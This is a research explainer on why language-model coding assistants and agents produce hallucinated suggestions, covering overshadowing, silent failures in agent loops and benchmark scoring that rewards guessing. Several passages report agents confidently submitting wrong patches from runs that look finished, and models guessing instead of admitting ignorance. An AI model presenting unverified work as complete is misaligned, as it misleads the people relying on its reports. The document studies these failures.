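# Hallucinated suggestions from language models: why they arise and how to catch them before a system acts

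## How a suggestion is made and how it can be wrong

A large language model is a statistical program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. Many everyday tools now run on one, including code editors that offer the next line, assistants that propose commands and chatbots that supply references. A suggestion system turns the model's output into a proposed continuation, change or command, which a person or another program may then accept. Some proposals name something that does not exist, such as a software library nobody wrote, and others name something real that does not suit the case. Researchers call such output a hallucination. It reads as fluently as correct output, so readers often cannot detect the error from the wording alone.

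Most of the controlled evidence comes from programming, where researchers can check a suggestion against the text of a file, the functions in a library, or a registry. A registry is the public index from which programmers install packages, which are named bundles of reusable code. The main registry for Python is PyPI, and the main one for JavaScript is npm.

In a made-up example, a Python file contains a function, `download(url, path)`, that fetches a file from the web with the popular `requests` library and saves it to disk. The connection sometimes drops, so the programmer wants the function to try three times before giving up.

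### From the prompt to the changed file

The process starts with choosing what to send to the model. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Microsoft's CodeAI and VS Code teams, 2026) describes how the editor assembles the prompt for this widely used coding assistant from code the programmer viewed recently, the current file with numbered lines, a record of recent edits, and the line where the cursor sits. For the download task, that might mean the function itself, a second file that calls it, and the half-typed beginning of a loop. The list does not include the manual for `requests` or the contents of PyPI. Unless those are in an open file, whatever the model produces about them comes from its training.

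Even the model's context can be chosen by resemblance. An earlier version of Copilot searched the programmer's other open tabs for passages that matched the text around the cursor. GitHub (2023) found that a very low threshold for a match gave the best suggestions, and that including the best available match, even a poor one, was better than including nothing. Acceptance of suggestions rose by 5% in relative terms. This method helps on average, but it also routinely gives the model code that is only loosely similar.

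Software then cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. The model computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in that vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how often the system draws less likely tokens. The system draws one token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. This process is called next-token prediction. The probability of a whole suggestion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it.

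Suppose that after `for attempt in range(`, the model gives `3` a probability of 0.6, `5` a probability of 0.2, and `max` a probability of 0.1. If it samples `max`, the next token might be `_retries` with a probability of 0.9, because programmers often write `max_retries`. The full name had a probability of only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 before the model sampled `max`, but afterwards the model is very likely to complete it, even if the file doesn't define a variable called `max_retries`.

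Further training can shift these probabilities. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes rewarding a model for code that compiles, fits the task and uses modern interfaces. This makes good suggestions more likely, but it does not add a step that checks whether a name exists.

The model's output is still only text, and the editor has to parse it. In Copilot, each proposed edit includes a file path, a line number and a quoted line of existing code. The Microsoft teams list seventeen ways such an edit can be malformed. They class thirteen as critical, meaning the editor cannot correctly parse or apply the edit, or the result has a visible defect such as a duplicated line. The other four waste space but do no harm.

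If an edit parses successfully, it appears on screen, often as faint "ghost text" after the cursor, and the file changes only if the programmer accepts it. The model can also choose to suggest nothing by returning an empty response. In one offline test on recorded editing sessions, the released Copilot model did so 47% of the time.

### Completions, gaps, next edits and agents

The oldest form of suggestion is completion at the cursor, where the model can only continue what the programmer has typed. Completion accounts for more than 70% of the opportunities for an edit in Copilot. Limiting the model to continuation can produce a bad suggestion. In an example from the Microsoft teams, a programmer working on a file about feeding fish to penguins has typed `Fa` as the start of a class name. A completion model can only add letters, so it suggests `FastingPenguin`. A model that can change existing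 text replaces `Fa` with `Fish`.

To fill a gap, the model receives the text on both sides of the cursor and predicts what belongs between them. If the line after the gap in `download` saves a variable called `response`, the new code has to create that variable. The later text narrows the options but doesn't guarantee a correct suggestion.

Next edit prediction can suggest changes away from the cursor. *Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as inferring both the location and the content of the next change from the programmer's recent actions. For example, if the programmer adds an `attempts` argument to `download`, the system might propose a matching change in another file that calls the function. Such a proposal can have the right content but the wrong location.

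In all of these cases a person decides whether to act on the suggestion, but an agent is a program that acts on a model's proposals itself. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model produces either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, such as running a command. If it requests a command, the surrounding software runs it, appends the output to the prompt, and queries the model again. One instruction from a user can set off hundreds of these rounds. Under its rules, Codex asks the user for permission before running some commands, but it runs many others without asking.

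### Existence, fit and syntax

A hallucinated suggestion is a proposal that refers to something that does not exist, or that presents a real thing as suited to a case it does not fit. The download task could produce any of these four:

- `import easy_download_retry`, when no registry lists a package of that name.
- `requests.get(url, retries=3)`, although `get` accepts no parameter called `retries`.
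- An edit to the line `response = requests.get(url)`, when the file actually reads `r = requests.get(url, timeout=10)`.
- A call to `retry_later(url)`, a real function in the same project that queues the address for a job the following night.

The package, the parameter and the quoted line do not exist, and a program can confirm this by checking the registry, the library or the file. `retry_later` passes every such check but is the wrong choice here. Detecting that error requires some account of what the programmer wanted, which no registry contains.

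A syntax error differs from a hallucination. If the suggestion leaves out the colon after `for attempt in range(3)`, Python cannot parse the file, but the suggestion has not referred to anything that doesn't exist. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) compares this to a grammatical mistake in ordinary language. It reserves "hallucination" for code that contradicts facts about existing libraries, their interfaces, or the context the user provided.

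Ordinary bugs are harder to distinguish from hallucinations. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) propose testing whether a perfect debugger could fix the code without changing what it is grounded in. By this test, a loop that runs twice instead of three times is an ordinary bug, because changing one number fixes it. An import of a nonexistent module is a hallucination, because the only fix is to replace the import.

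They admit that using a real function for the wrong purpose is a borderline case. They call it an error if the function could meet the request under some reading, and a hallucination if the model's output describes behavior that the function lacks. By that rule, `retry_later` becomes a hallucination once the model adds a comment such as "tries three times". The definition above is somewhat broader, because a suggestion made in answer to a request already implies that it meets the request, even without the comment.

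*Hallucination in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025), a case study from the car industry, notes that no taxonomy of hallucinations is universally accepted. Two published taxonomies show how much the categories can differ.

In *Hallucination by Code Generation LLMs*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) classify hallucinations by the observable error: code that does not parse, code that crashes, code that runs but misses the requirement, and code with quality problems such as security holes. Under this scheme, a missing colon counts as a hallucination. In *LLM Hallucinations in Practical Code Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) classify them by what the code conflicts with: the task requirements, general knowledge about libraries and the subject area, or the particular project. None of their eight subtypes is a syntax error. They labeled the output of six models, all now old, on 230 Python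 tasks from real projects. Of the hallucinations they found, 44% conflicted with the task requirements, 32% with general knowledge, and 25% with the project.

Neither scheme separates whether a suggested item exists from whether it fits the task. Lee and colleagues' scheme puts the invented `retries` parameter and the misused `retry_later` in different categories, but only because one crashes and the other runs. Zhang and colleagues' subtype for misused programming interfaces includes both a call that passes a nonexistent `year` parameter to a real Python function and the choice of a real function that resembles the right one.

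Invented names also appear elsewhere in their scheme. One model called `generate_default_schema`, which did not exist in the project, instead of `generate_default_observer_schema_dict`, and the scheme counts this as a conflict with the project. Such categories help in studying what a model got wrong, but existence and fit are more practical for choosing a check, because a lookup can establish whether something exists but is little help in judging whether it fits.

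### Clean and silent failure

The consequences of accepting a faulty suggestion matter as much as the fault itself. In a clean failure, the computer rejects the action or the action has no effect, and the system receives an error. In a silent failure, the action has the wrong effect and no error appears.

The invented package usually produces a clear error because the installer cannot find the name, unless someone has since registered it. The `retries` parameter raises an error as soon as Python runs the line, but that error can be hidden. Retry code normally catches errors and tries again, and code that catches every kind of error will discard this one three times and then report a failed download, as if the network were down.

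The edit with the wrong quoted line fails cleanly if the applier, the program that carries out edits on a file, requires an exact match. An applier that accepts the closest match may change the wrong line. The call to `retry_later` always fails silently. The address goes into the queue and the function returns, but there is no file. Faults of existence thus tend to cause clean failures and faults of fit silent ones, but not always, and the outcome depends on the surrounding software.

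Other authors use "silent" to describe an agent's whole run. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) uses it for a run that fails its task but ends on a correct step, so the final state shows no sign of the mistake. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) uses "silent semantic failure" for a well-formed but wrong patch from a run that looks finished. Mehta also counts the tasks on which an agent submits a patch in all five of its runs but none of the patches works.

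Mehta gave four models 50 bug reports from real Python projects. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run, but only 44% of its patches passed the project's tests, and on 19 of the 50 tasks all five of its patches failed. The wrong patches for a given task also resembled one another, so running the agent again and comparing the answers would not have exposed the errors. Newer models have since replaced these, and many of the wrong patches probably came from misreading the bug report rather than from hallucination in the narrower sense, but the results still show that a finished run is weak evidence of a correct patch.

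The difference between clean and silent failure matters more when no person reviews the result. A programmer who sees `retry_later` on screen may question the word "later", but an agent has only what its tools return. In a loop like the one in Codex, a clean failure adds an error message to the next prompt, which can steer the model toward a repair. A silent failure adds nothing, or adds output that looks like success, so the model generates every later step from a false record.

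*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that, at its second step, ran a command to enter the folder of a code repository. The command did not take the agent there, but it printed nothing, just as it does when it succeeds. The agent then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to record its work and the tool reported that the folder was not a repository.

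This was an extreme case, but delay was common across the 1,184 failed runs in the study, which used models from 2025. The median decisive mistake came at step 7, and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build software in successive stages, similarly found that agents never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure. They repaired the error in 34 of the 50 stages where they did notice it.

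An error message does not guarantee a repair, though. Zhao and colleagues found that visible error signals appeared about equally often in successful runs (74%) and failed ones (72%). Before the point of no return, the agent responded to at least one such signal in 92% of successful runs, compared with 37% of failed ones. They recommend that agent software explicitly prompt the model to stop, verify and change course when such a signal appears.

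## How familiar wording overrides the detail that matters

A model can make a wrong suggestion even when its training data contained the right one. One cause is overshadowing, in which a frequent association in the training data suppresses a rarer one that shares most of its words. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea. The answer fits "famous" and "North Korea" but not "singer".

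### Two sets of facts that share most of their words

Overshadowing needs two sets of true statements that share some text. Each statement also has a distinguishing part and a correct output. In one of the paper's illustrations, "Year" follows "Happy New" and "Day" follows "Happy Groundhog". The shared text is "Happy", the distinguishing parts are "New" and "Groundhog", and the New Year greeting is more common.

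In the training text, "Year" follows "Happy" so often that "Happy" alone strongly predicts "Year". "Groundhog" favors "Day", but it appears in far fewer examples. If the influence of "Groundhog" is too weak, the model completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year". The completion is false even though every training statement was true, because the model has joined the prompt of one statement to the output of another.

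Two ratios describe the imbalance. Relative popularity, $P$, compares the number of statements in the commoner set, $m$, with the number in the rarer set, $n$. Relative length, $L$, compares the length of the whole prompt with the length of its distinguishing part, $x_b$:

$$P = \frac{m}{n} \qquad L = \frac{\text{len}(X_{\text{share}}) + \text{len}(x_b)}{\text{len}(x_b)}$$

In the prompt "A famous singer in North Korea is", the distinguishing part is "singer", which counts as one token. The other six words are the shared text, so $L = (6+1)/1 = 7$. That one token has to change the answer from politicians to singers.

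Zhang and colleagues measure the resulting errors with a relative hallucination rate, $R = \text{HR}/\text{RR}$. RR, the recall rate, is the probability that the model gives the common output to the common prompt, where it is correct. HR, the hallucination rate, is the probability that the model gives the same output to the rarer prompt, where it is wrong. Dividing by RR adjusts for how well the model learned the common output.

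This could happen in code. Suppose the training data has 500 examples in which the comment "download the public file and save it to disk" comes before `requests.get(url)`. Another 5 examples have "private" instead of "public" and use `requests.get(url, auth=login)`, which also sends a user name and password. Then $P = 500/5 = 100$ and, counting each word as a token, $L = 9$. If the model writes the call without `auth` for 90% of the public prompts and 36% of the private ones, $R = 0.36/0.90 = 0.4$.

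The plain call exists and runs, so a check for whether the call exists would pass it. When a request has no password, some websites send back their login page. The program would then save the login page under the private file's name and report no error.

Overshadowing could also produce names that do not exist. `urllib3`, another Python library for web requests, does accept an argument called `retries`. In a prompt about retrying a download, almost everything makes that argument more likely except the name `requests`. This plausibly explains the invented call `requests.get(url, retries=3)`, though the effect has not been measured in this case.

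### A tenfold imbalance adds a fixed amount of error

In experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that $R$ rises in a straight line with the logarithm of $P$:

$$R(P) = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the slope, and $P_c$ is the imbalance at which the predicted rate is zero. The effect of multiplying $P$ by ten does not depend on where $P$ started:

$$R(10P) - R(P) = \alpha\log\frac{10P}{P_c} - \alpha\log\frac{P}{P_c} = \alpha\log 10$$

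With base-10 logarithms and the made-up values $\alpha = 0.3$ and $P_c = 2$, the formula gives $R = 0$ at $P = 2$, 0.3 at $P = 20$, and 0.6 at $P = 200$, so each tenfold increase in $P$ adds 0.3 to $R$.

This means that removing overshadowing by adding data takes a lot of data. With 1,000 common statements and 10 rare ones, $P = 100$. Adding 90 rare statements brings $P$ down to 10 and lowers $R$ by 0.3. The next reduction of the same size takes another 900. Overshadowing also differs from simple ignorance of rare facts, because the formula depends only on the ratio. A fact with 1,000 examples is as likely to be overshadowed by one with 100,000 as a fact with 10 examples is by one with 1,000.

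The straight line can hold only over a limited range, because $R$ cannot be negative and should not normally exceed 1. With the values above, $R$ would pass 1 at a $P$ of about 4,300. The experiments covered ratios from 2 to 100.

Formulas of the same form describe the effects of relative length, $R(L) = \beta \log(L/L_c)$, and model size, $R(S) = \gamma \log(S/S_c)$. To obtain all three formulas, the researchers trained models from scratch on artificial statements assembled from tokens sampled from a vocabulary. Artificial statements let them set $P$ and $L$ exactly, which they couldn't do with ordinary text because it contains too many ways of expressing a fact to count. They built 100 different pairs of sets for each value of $P$ and changed one factor at a time.

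The models ranged from 160 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and common patterns overshadowed rare distinctions more in the larger ones. The researchers think this is because larger models compress their training data more efficiently, which merges rare distinctions into common patterns, but they did not test this directly.

The finding on size warrants caution. The comparison mixes several families of models, which differ in more than size. The paper gives the dataset's size as 19.6 million tokens in one place and 1.96 million in another, both tiny compared with the trillions used in ordinary training. Models of 13 billion parameters are also small by current standards. $R$ covers only prompts with a strong rival, so a larger model can have a higher $R$ and still make fewer errors overall.

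Two later studies found other mixed effects of model size, though neither measured overshadowing itself. In *ShadowBench* (2026), which tests whether models can recall a name from its associations, the advantage of popular names over obscure ones grew with model size. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) found that larger models had smaller gaps in their knowledge but lost accuracy faster over the course of a response.

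Zhang and colleagues then tested whether their formulas could predict errors in English. They fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a smaller dataset of invented facts. In one set, five events took place in Dubai and one in Istanbul. The formulas from the artificial data predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%, equivalent to predicting 54% when the true rate is 50%. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to random tokens, but the researchers still controlled how often each fact appeared.

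The evidence from ordinary training data is weaker. The researchers asked OLMo, a model with public training data, who was *not* a theoretical physicist known for the theory of relativity, and it named Albert Einstein. They counted 11,365 mentions for the affirmative version and 7,265 for the negative one, a ratio of only about 1.6. They also asked GPT-4o about a version of Schrödinger's thought experiment in which the cat starts out dead instead of alive. When the question was short, the model correctly gave a 0% chance of finding the cat alive. When the question described the box at greater length, it answered 50%. That fits the formula for $L$, but the longer prompt also resembles the famous version more closely, so length may not be the cause.

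### Recovering the suppressed answer

If the distinguishing word has too little influence, software can try to amplify it. The method in Zhang and colleagues' paper runs the model on the full prompt, $X$, and again on a copy, $X'$, with the suspect word masked. It then scores each plausible output $y$ by how much the word raised its probability:

$$\text{score}(y) = \log p(y \mid X) - \log p(y \mid X')$$

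Suppose a model gives "Kim Jong Un" a probability of 0.50 with the word "singer" in the prompt and 0.60 without it, and gives a real singer's name 0.10 with the word and 0.01 without it. "Kim Jong Un" is still the more likely output, but adding "singer" makes the real singer's name ten times as likely and "Kim Jong Un" slightly less likely, so the real singer's name gets the higher score.

This method raised a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's accuracy on questions about the dates of invented events from 41.4% to 65.0%. But it lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 42.7% to 41.2%. It also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide.

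The improvement suggests that the model often gives the right answer some probability even when it outputs the wrong one. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found something similar when it examined confident errors in two small models. For well-known facts, the right answer was among the five likeliest tokens more than half the time. For obscure facts, it ranked much lower and was outside the top 100 over a third of the time. Overshadowing describes the errors on well-known facts well. Errors on obscure facts look more like missing knowledge, and training that rewards guessing also contributes to them.

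### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Familiarity can also come from the form of a sentence. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) defines a sentence pattern as a sequence of parts of speech, such as adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. If most geography questions in the training data have one pattern and most cooking questions have another, a model can learn to treat the pattern as a sign of the subject. This is a spurious correlation, a link that holds in the training data but doesn't make an answer correct. Similar links can mislead programs that screen for hallucinations.

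To create such links deliberately, the researchers took pairs of related names, such as Paris and France, from a database derived from Wikipedia and gave each type of fact its own sentence pattern. Facts about countries used the words "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with", and facts about genres used "evidently shares an established relationship with". Both mean only that two things are related, so swapping them should not affect the answer. They fine-tuned three sizes of OLMo 2, the successor to OLMo, on 21,606 such examples.

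Replacing the usual pattern with one from another subject area reduced the 13-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 0.94 to 0.40, the 7-billion model's from 0.92 to 0.51, and the 1-billion model's from 0.93 to 0.42. Simple memorization of the pairs cannot explain this, because a model that had memorized a pair should still recall it when the sentence changes.

The models were also fairly insensitive to meaning within a familiar pattern. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, the largest model still gave the trained answer 93% of the time. One model even answered "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a nonsense question with the same pattern as "Where is Paris located?". But accuracy on nonsense prompts in the usual pattern was only 0.13 to 0.24 across the three model sizes, so the pattern alone rarely produced the answer.

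This experiment tied each subject area to a single sentence pattern, a much tighter link than most that a model would learn from ordinary text. The researchers looked for the same effect in existing models and reported that GPT-4o's accuracy at judging the sentiment of short messages fell from 0.69 to 0.36 when they changed the pattern. But they sorted patterns into familiar and unfamiliar partly by whether the model had already answered correctly with them, so the sorting itself accounts for some of the gap. They also could not confirm that GPT-4o's training included those patterns, and they did not test reasoning models.

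### Whether wrong answers are the popular ones

If models tend to favor frequent associations, their wrong answers should often name well-known things. In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) asked models who directed a film, who performed a song, and where a basketball player was born. They measured the popularity of each thing by counting its Wikipedia pages in different languages. For ChatGPT (the older GPT-3.5 Turbo model), about 40% to 70% of the wrong answers named something more popular than the right answer. About 20% to 40% named something that appeared with the subject of the question in more Wikipedia articles than the right answer did, as when a model gives a film's producer instead of its director.

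The first range is weaker evidence than it may seem because it includes 50%, and about half the wrong answers would be more popular than the right ones if the model picked them at random from the same pool. The three topics also differ. For basketball players, the median wrong city had a popularity score of 186 and the median right city 75, and the model gave the same few cities repeatedly. The pattern was reversed for films, where the median wrong director scored 5 and the median right one 21. Popularity seems to matter most where the model has little information about the subject and gives a famous name instead.

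When the model gave wrong answers about films and songs, it was also more confident if the answer and the subject often appeared together, with correlations of 0.50 and 0.66. There was almost no correlation for basketball. The researchers acknowledge that all of these findings are correlational, and they had no access to the models' training data.

In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) replaced randomly chosen wrong options in multiple-choice questions with more famous ones, keeping each question and its right answer fixed. Accuracy fell from 70.1% to 64.5% for o1-mini, an early reasoning model, and from 65.1% to 58.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It rose by about a percentage point for two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, perhaps because a famous but irrelevant name is easy to eliminate. The researchers also report strong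 correlations between being wrong and choosing a popular option. These correlations partly result from the design, since every wrong option in the hardest version was more popular than the right one.

Overall fame may be the wrong thing to measure. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, wrote descriptions that fit two similar scientists, then added one fact that excluded one of them. The excluded scientist was the more famous one in 61.3% of the questions, yet every model tested made fewer errors on those questions than on the rest. GPT-5.2, with more time to reason, was wrong 8.2% of the time on those questions and 13.5% on the rest. Hu, Tong and colleagues suggest that the misleading link is between a particular person and a particular attribute, such as a prize or an institution. This fits the definition of $P$, which counts competing statements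 with shared wording, not general fame.

Learned associations explain only some errors. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separated errors that follow a learned association with the subject from other errors. For Llama 3 8B, association errors rose from 1% of answers about the least popular subjects to 14% of answers about the most popular. Other errors fell from 94% to 34% of answers, but were still the majority of errors for the most popular subjects.

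### More than matching words

Some errors are hard to explain by shared wording, although results like these seem to support the view that language models only match surface patterns in text. Critics often call such models "stochastic parrots", a phrase that Emily Bender and three co-authors introduced in 2021.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Chameleons*, placed an irrelevant sentence before a factual prompt. Llama 3 8B correctly completed "The original language of A Secret was" with "French", but answered "Japanese" when a sentence about the Honda Civic came first. Neither the sentence nor the prompt mentions Japan. The researchers attribute the error to the model combining the category the prompt calls for, languages, with a feature from the irrelevant sentence, Honda's home country. They call this class-based misgeneralization.

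Researchers annotated 500 likely answers that emerged only after they had added an irrelevant sentence. Of these, 84.4% belonged to the right category, 81.6% used an identifiable feature of the irrelevant sentence, and 71.0% did both. Accuracy fell only slightly on average, from 47.2% to 43.1% for Llama 3, but 38.3% of its answers changed, many presumably from one wrong answer to another. The effect was about as common in the 70-billion-parameter version.

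The researchers also found that words for the category, such as "languages", scored highly in the model's earlier layers (layers are the successive stages of its computation), while the names of particular languages scored higher in later ones. Information from the prompt and from the irrelevant sentence traveled by separate routes, and the stronger one determined the answer. When the researchers blocked the irrelevant sentence in two key layers, 465 of 1,000 affected answers switched back to one based on the prompt. This is evidence that those layers help cause the effect, though more than half of the answers did not switch.

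The Honda case is good evidence against "mere pattern matching" if the phrase means repeating familiar strings of words, because the model used a category and a fact about a company to produce an answer that appears nowhere in the prompt. But the phrase could also mean following learned associations whether or not they are relevant to the question, and the Honda case is an example of that. Cheng and colleagues say their results do not contradict the argument that models trained only on text lack real understanding.

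Comparing words may therefore not reveal where an error in a code suggestion came from. Copilot used to add loosely similar passages from other open files, and these could have influenced a suggestion even if none of the names in it came from them. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments used short factual sentences.

Models do not always fall back on familiar facts, either. *MemoReason* (2026) kept the familiar names in a document but changed its numbers and dates, then asked questions that required reasoning about the new values. If the names triggered memorized facts, wrong answers should often have repeated the original values. Across four models, they did so at an average rate of only 2% to 3%. Questions that a model always answered correctly counted as zero, which lowers the figure, but such a low rate is still hard to reconcile with a strong and general pull toward memorized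 answers.

### Newer models and reasoning

Reasoning models generate intermediate text before they answer, which gives a neglected detail another chance to affect the result. Several tests from 2026 used recent models, but some of these tests did not turn reasoning on.

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 30 popular riddles and on versions altered to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, simply because three days have passed. Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 84.9% on the originals and 50.7% on the altered versions. People averaged 50.5% on the originals and 80.5% on the altered versions. The more completely a model had memorized a riddle, the worse it tended to do on the altered version,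 much as overshadowing would predict. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) reports a similar error with an altered version of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle about choosing between three doors. Several models recommended switching doors, which is the standard solution but was wrong in this version.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a question that spread on social media about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommended walking, which leaves the car at home. The researchers tested seven open models at distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. For comparison, they did the same with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking a short distance makes sense.

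If the need for the car governed the answer, distance would not matter at the car wash. Instead, the preference for walking fell with distance in much the same way for both trips. If $s(d)$ is the log-odds of walking over driving at distance $d$, the results approximately followed

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a roughly constant shift toward driving. With made-up numbers, if a short distance gives walking a score of +8 and the car wash subtracts 5, the total is +3, and the model still recommends walking by odds of about 20 to 1. The word "wash" has an effect, but the short distance outweighs it.

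They also wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, reverses the sensible choice. Let $p_A$ be how often a model makes the more cautious choice when the situation requires it, and $p_R$ how often it does so when the situation does not. The difference, $p_A - p_R$, measures how well the model responds to the edit. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.88, about the same as human raters at 0.87, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.82 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. The stronger models rarely missed a real constraint, but they more often applied one that the edit had removed. A test containing only trick questions would have rewarded that habit.

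Hu and colleagues compared the same model with more and less reasoning, which that study did not do. They used 2,925 questions about pairs of scientists, and the table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

| Model | Less reasoning | More reasoning | Less reasoning, with both scientists' profiles in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 6.2 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2 | 10.6 | 3.4 |
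| GPT-5.2 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5 | 3.1 | 0 |

More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a great deal, GPT-5.2 a little, and Gemini not at all. However, Gemini helped write the questions, which may partly explain its low error rates. Lack of knowledge was not the main problem. When the researchers asked about the deciding fact separately for each scientist, the models answered both questions correctly in 36% to 80% of the cases they had got wrong, depending on the model and setting, and both incorrectly in at most 5.5%.

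Supplying the profiles nearly eliminated the errors, and when the models also reasoned more, they made none. But on another 500 questions, about everyday choices, the models chose wrongly between 3.6% and 36.4% of the time even though the prompt contained the deciding constraint. The profiles stated the deciding fact outright, whereas the everyday questions often required the model to infer what the constraint implied, such as that a mechanic who wants to watch a tractor's drive belt under load needs the tractor there.

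## Why a model guesses when it does not know

Overshadowing suppresses a fact the model has learned. Often, though, the model never learned the fact and still produces a specific, well-formed answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

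All three answers at least had the form of a date. The system always picks some token, and "I don't know" is only one possible continuation. In ordinary text, a package name nearly always follows `npm install`, and a remark that no such package exists hardly ever does. A model can therefore learn very well what package names look like while learning little about which ones are real.

In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) gave the Pythia family of research models the opening of lists about people who do not exist, such as 25 manga drawn by an invented artist. No model declined. Models with under a billion parameters invented about 15% of their answers, while larger ones invented over 30% and repeated themselves less. Asking for a numbered list of 25 encourages invention, but in further tests models kept inventing even after the researchers showed them examples of abstaining.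 These are old models with little or no training in following instructions, so the result is better evidence of where the habit comes from than of how current models behave.

### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues explain why models guess by relating answering a question to an easier task, classifying a given answer as valid or invalid. They use the model itself as the classifier. If each question has $e$ plausible false answers, the classifier accepts an answer when the model gives it a probability above $1/e$. They evaluate the classifier on a test set of half true answers from the training text and half false answers picked at random.

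Suppose the judge accepts 10% of the false answers. Each of those has a probability above $1/e$, so together they take up more than 10% of what the model would write. When the judge rejects a true answer, the model has given that answer almost no probability, and most of what is missing has gone to false ones. Each half of the test counts for half the judge's error rate, $m$, so the model's own error rate is roughly at least twice $m$:

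$$\text{err} \ge 2m - \frac{v}{e} - \delta$$

Here $v$ is the number of acceptable answers to each question. For birthdays, $v$ is 2 (the right date and "I don't know") and $e$ is 364. If the judge is wrong 10% of the time, the model's error rate must be at least 19.5% minus $\delta$.

The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the share of the model's output that the judge would accept and the share of the training text it would accept. Initial training on text tends to make $\delta$ small, because a model with a large gap could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities. A program that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but its $\delta$ is large. The theorem therefore makes hallucination inevitable only for systems that closely imitate their training text.

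How often a model must be wrong depends on the kind of fact. It can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, the researchers use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the chance that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen exactly once. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

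The bound is approximate because it leaves out corrections that shrink as the training data grows. By the paper's formula, the main correction lowers the bound by 12 percentage points with a million training examples and by half a point with a billion. The result also assumes that the facts follow no pattern. Package names only partly fit this assumption because they follow conventions, but no one can tell from the spelling of `easy_download_retry` whether it has been published.

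The theory defines truth narrowly. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the 2024 version, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents could produce, so a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia. The 2025 version starts from a set of valid statements and assumes that the training data contains only those. Neither version helps much with `retry_later`, which exists but does the wrong job.

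### Scoring that rewards a guess

Later training could teach a model to decline, but developers also want high scores on public tests, and most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and a guess on any of the other 40 has a 25% chance of being right. The model that leaves those 40 blank scores 60, while the one that guesses scores 70 on average, despite giving about 30 wrong answers.

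Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine grade this way, including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model's patch fixes a real bug report. An agent gains nothing on SWE-bench by reporting that it has no fix, which may be part of why GPT-5 submitted a patch in all of Mehta's runs.

They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions for each question and taking off $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being right, attempting it is worthwhile when

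$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. A threshold of 50% means losing 1 point per error, and 90% means losing 9. At 75% the penalty is 3, although the paper prints 2. With that penalty, the cautious model still scores 60 and the guessing model falls to 60 + 10 − 90 = −20.

The argument about incentives is sound, but the paper doesn't include an experiment in which different scoring made a model guess less. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) also blames scoring without penalties, but adds that attempts that might fail are useful in some work, such as coding a new feature. A failed attempt does little harm if a test catches it.

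### When a suggestion is worth showing

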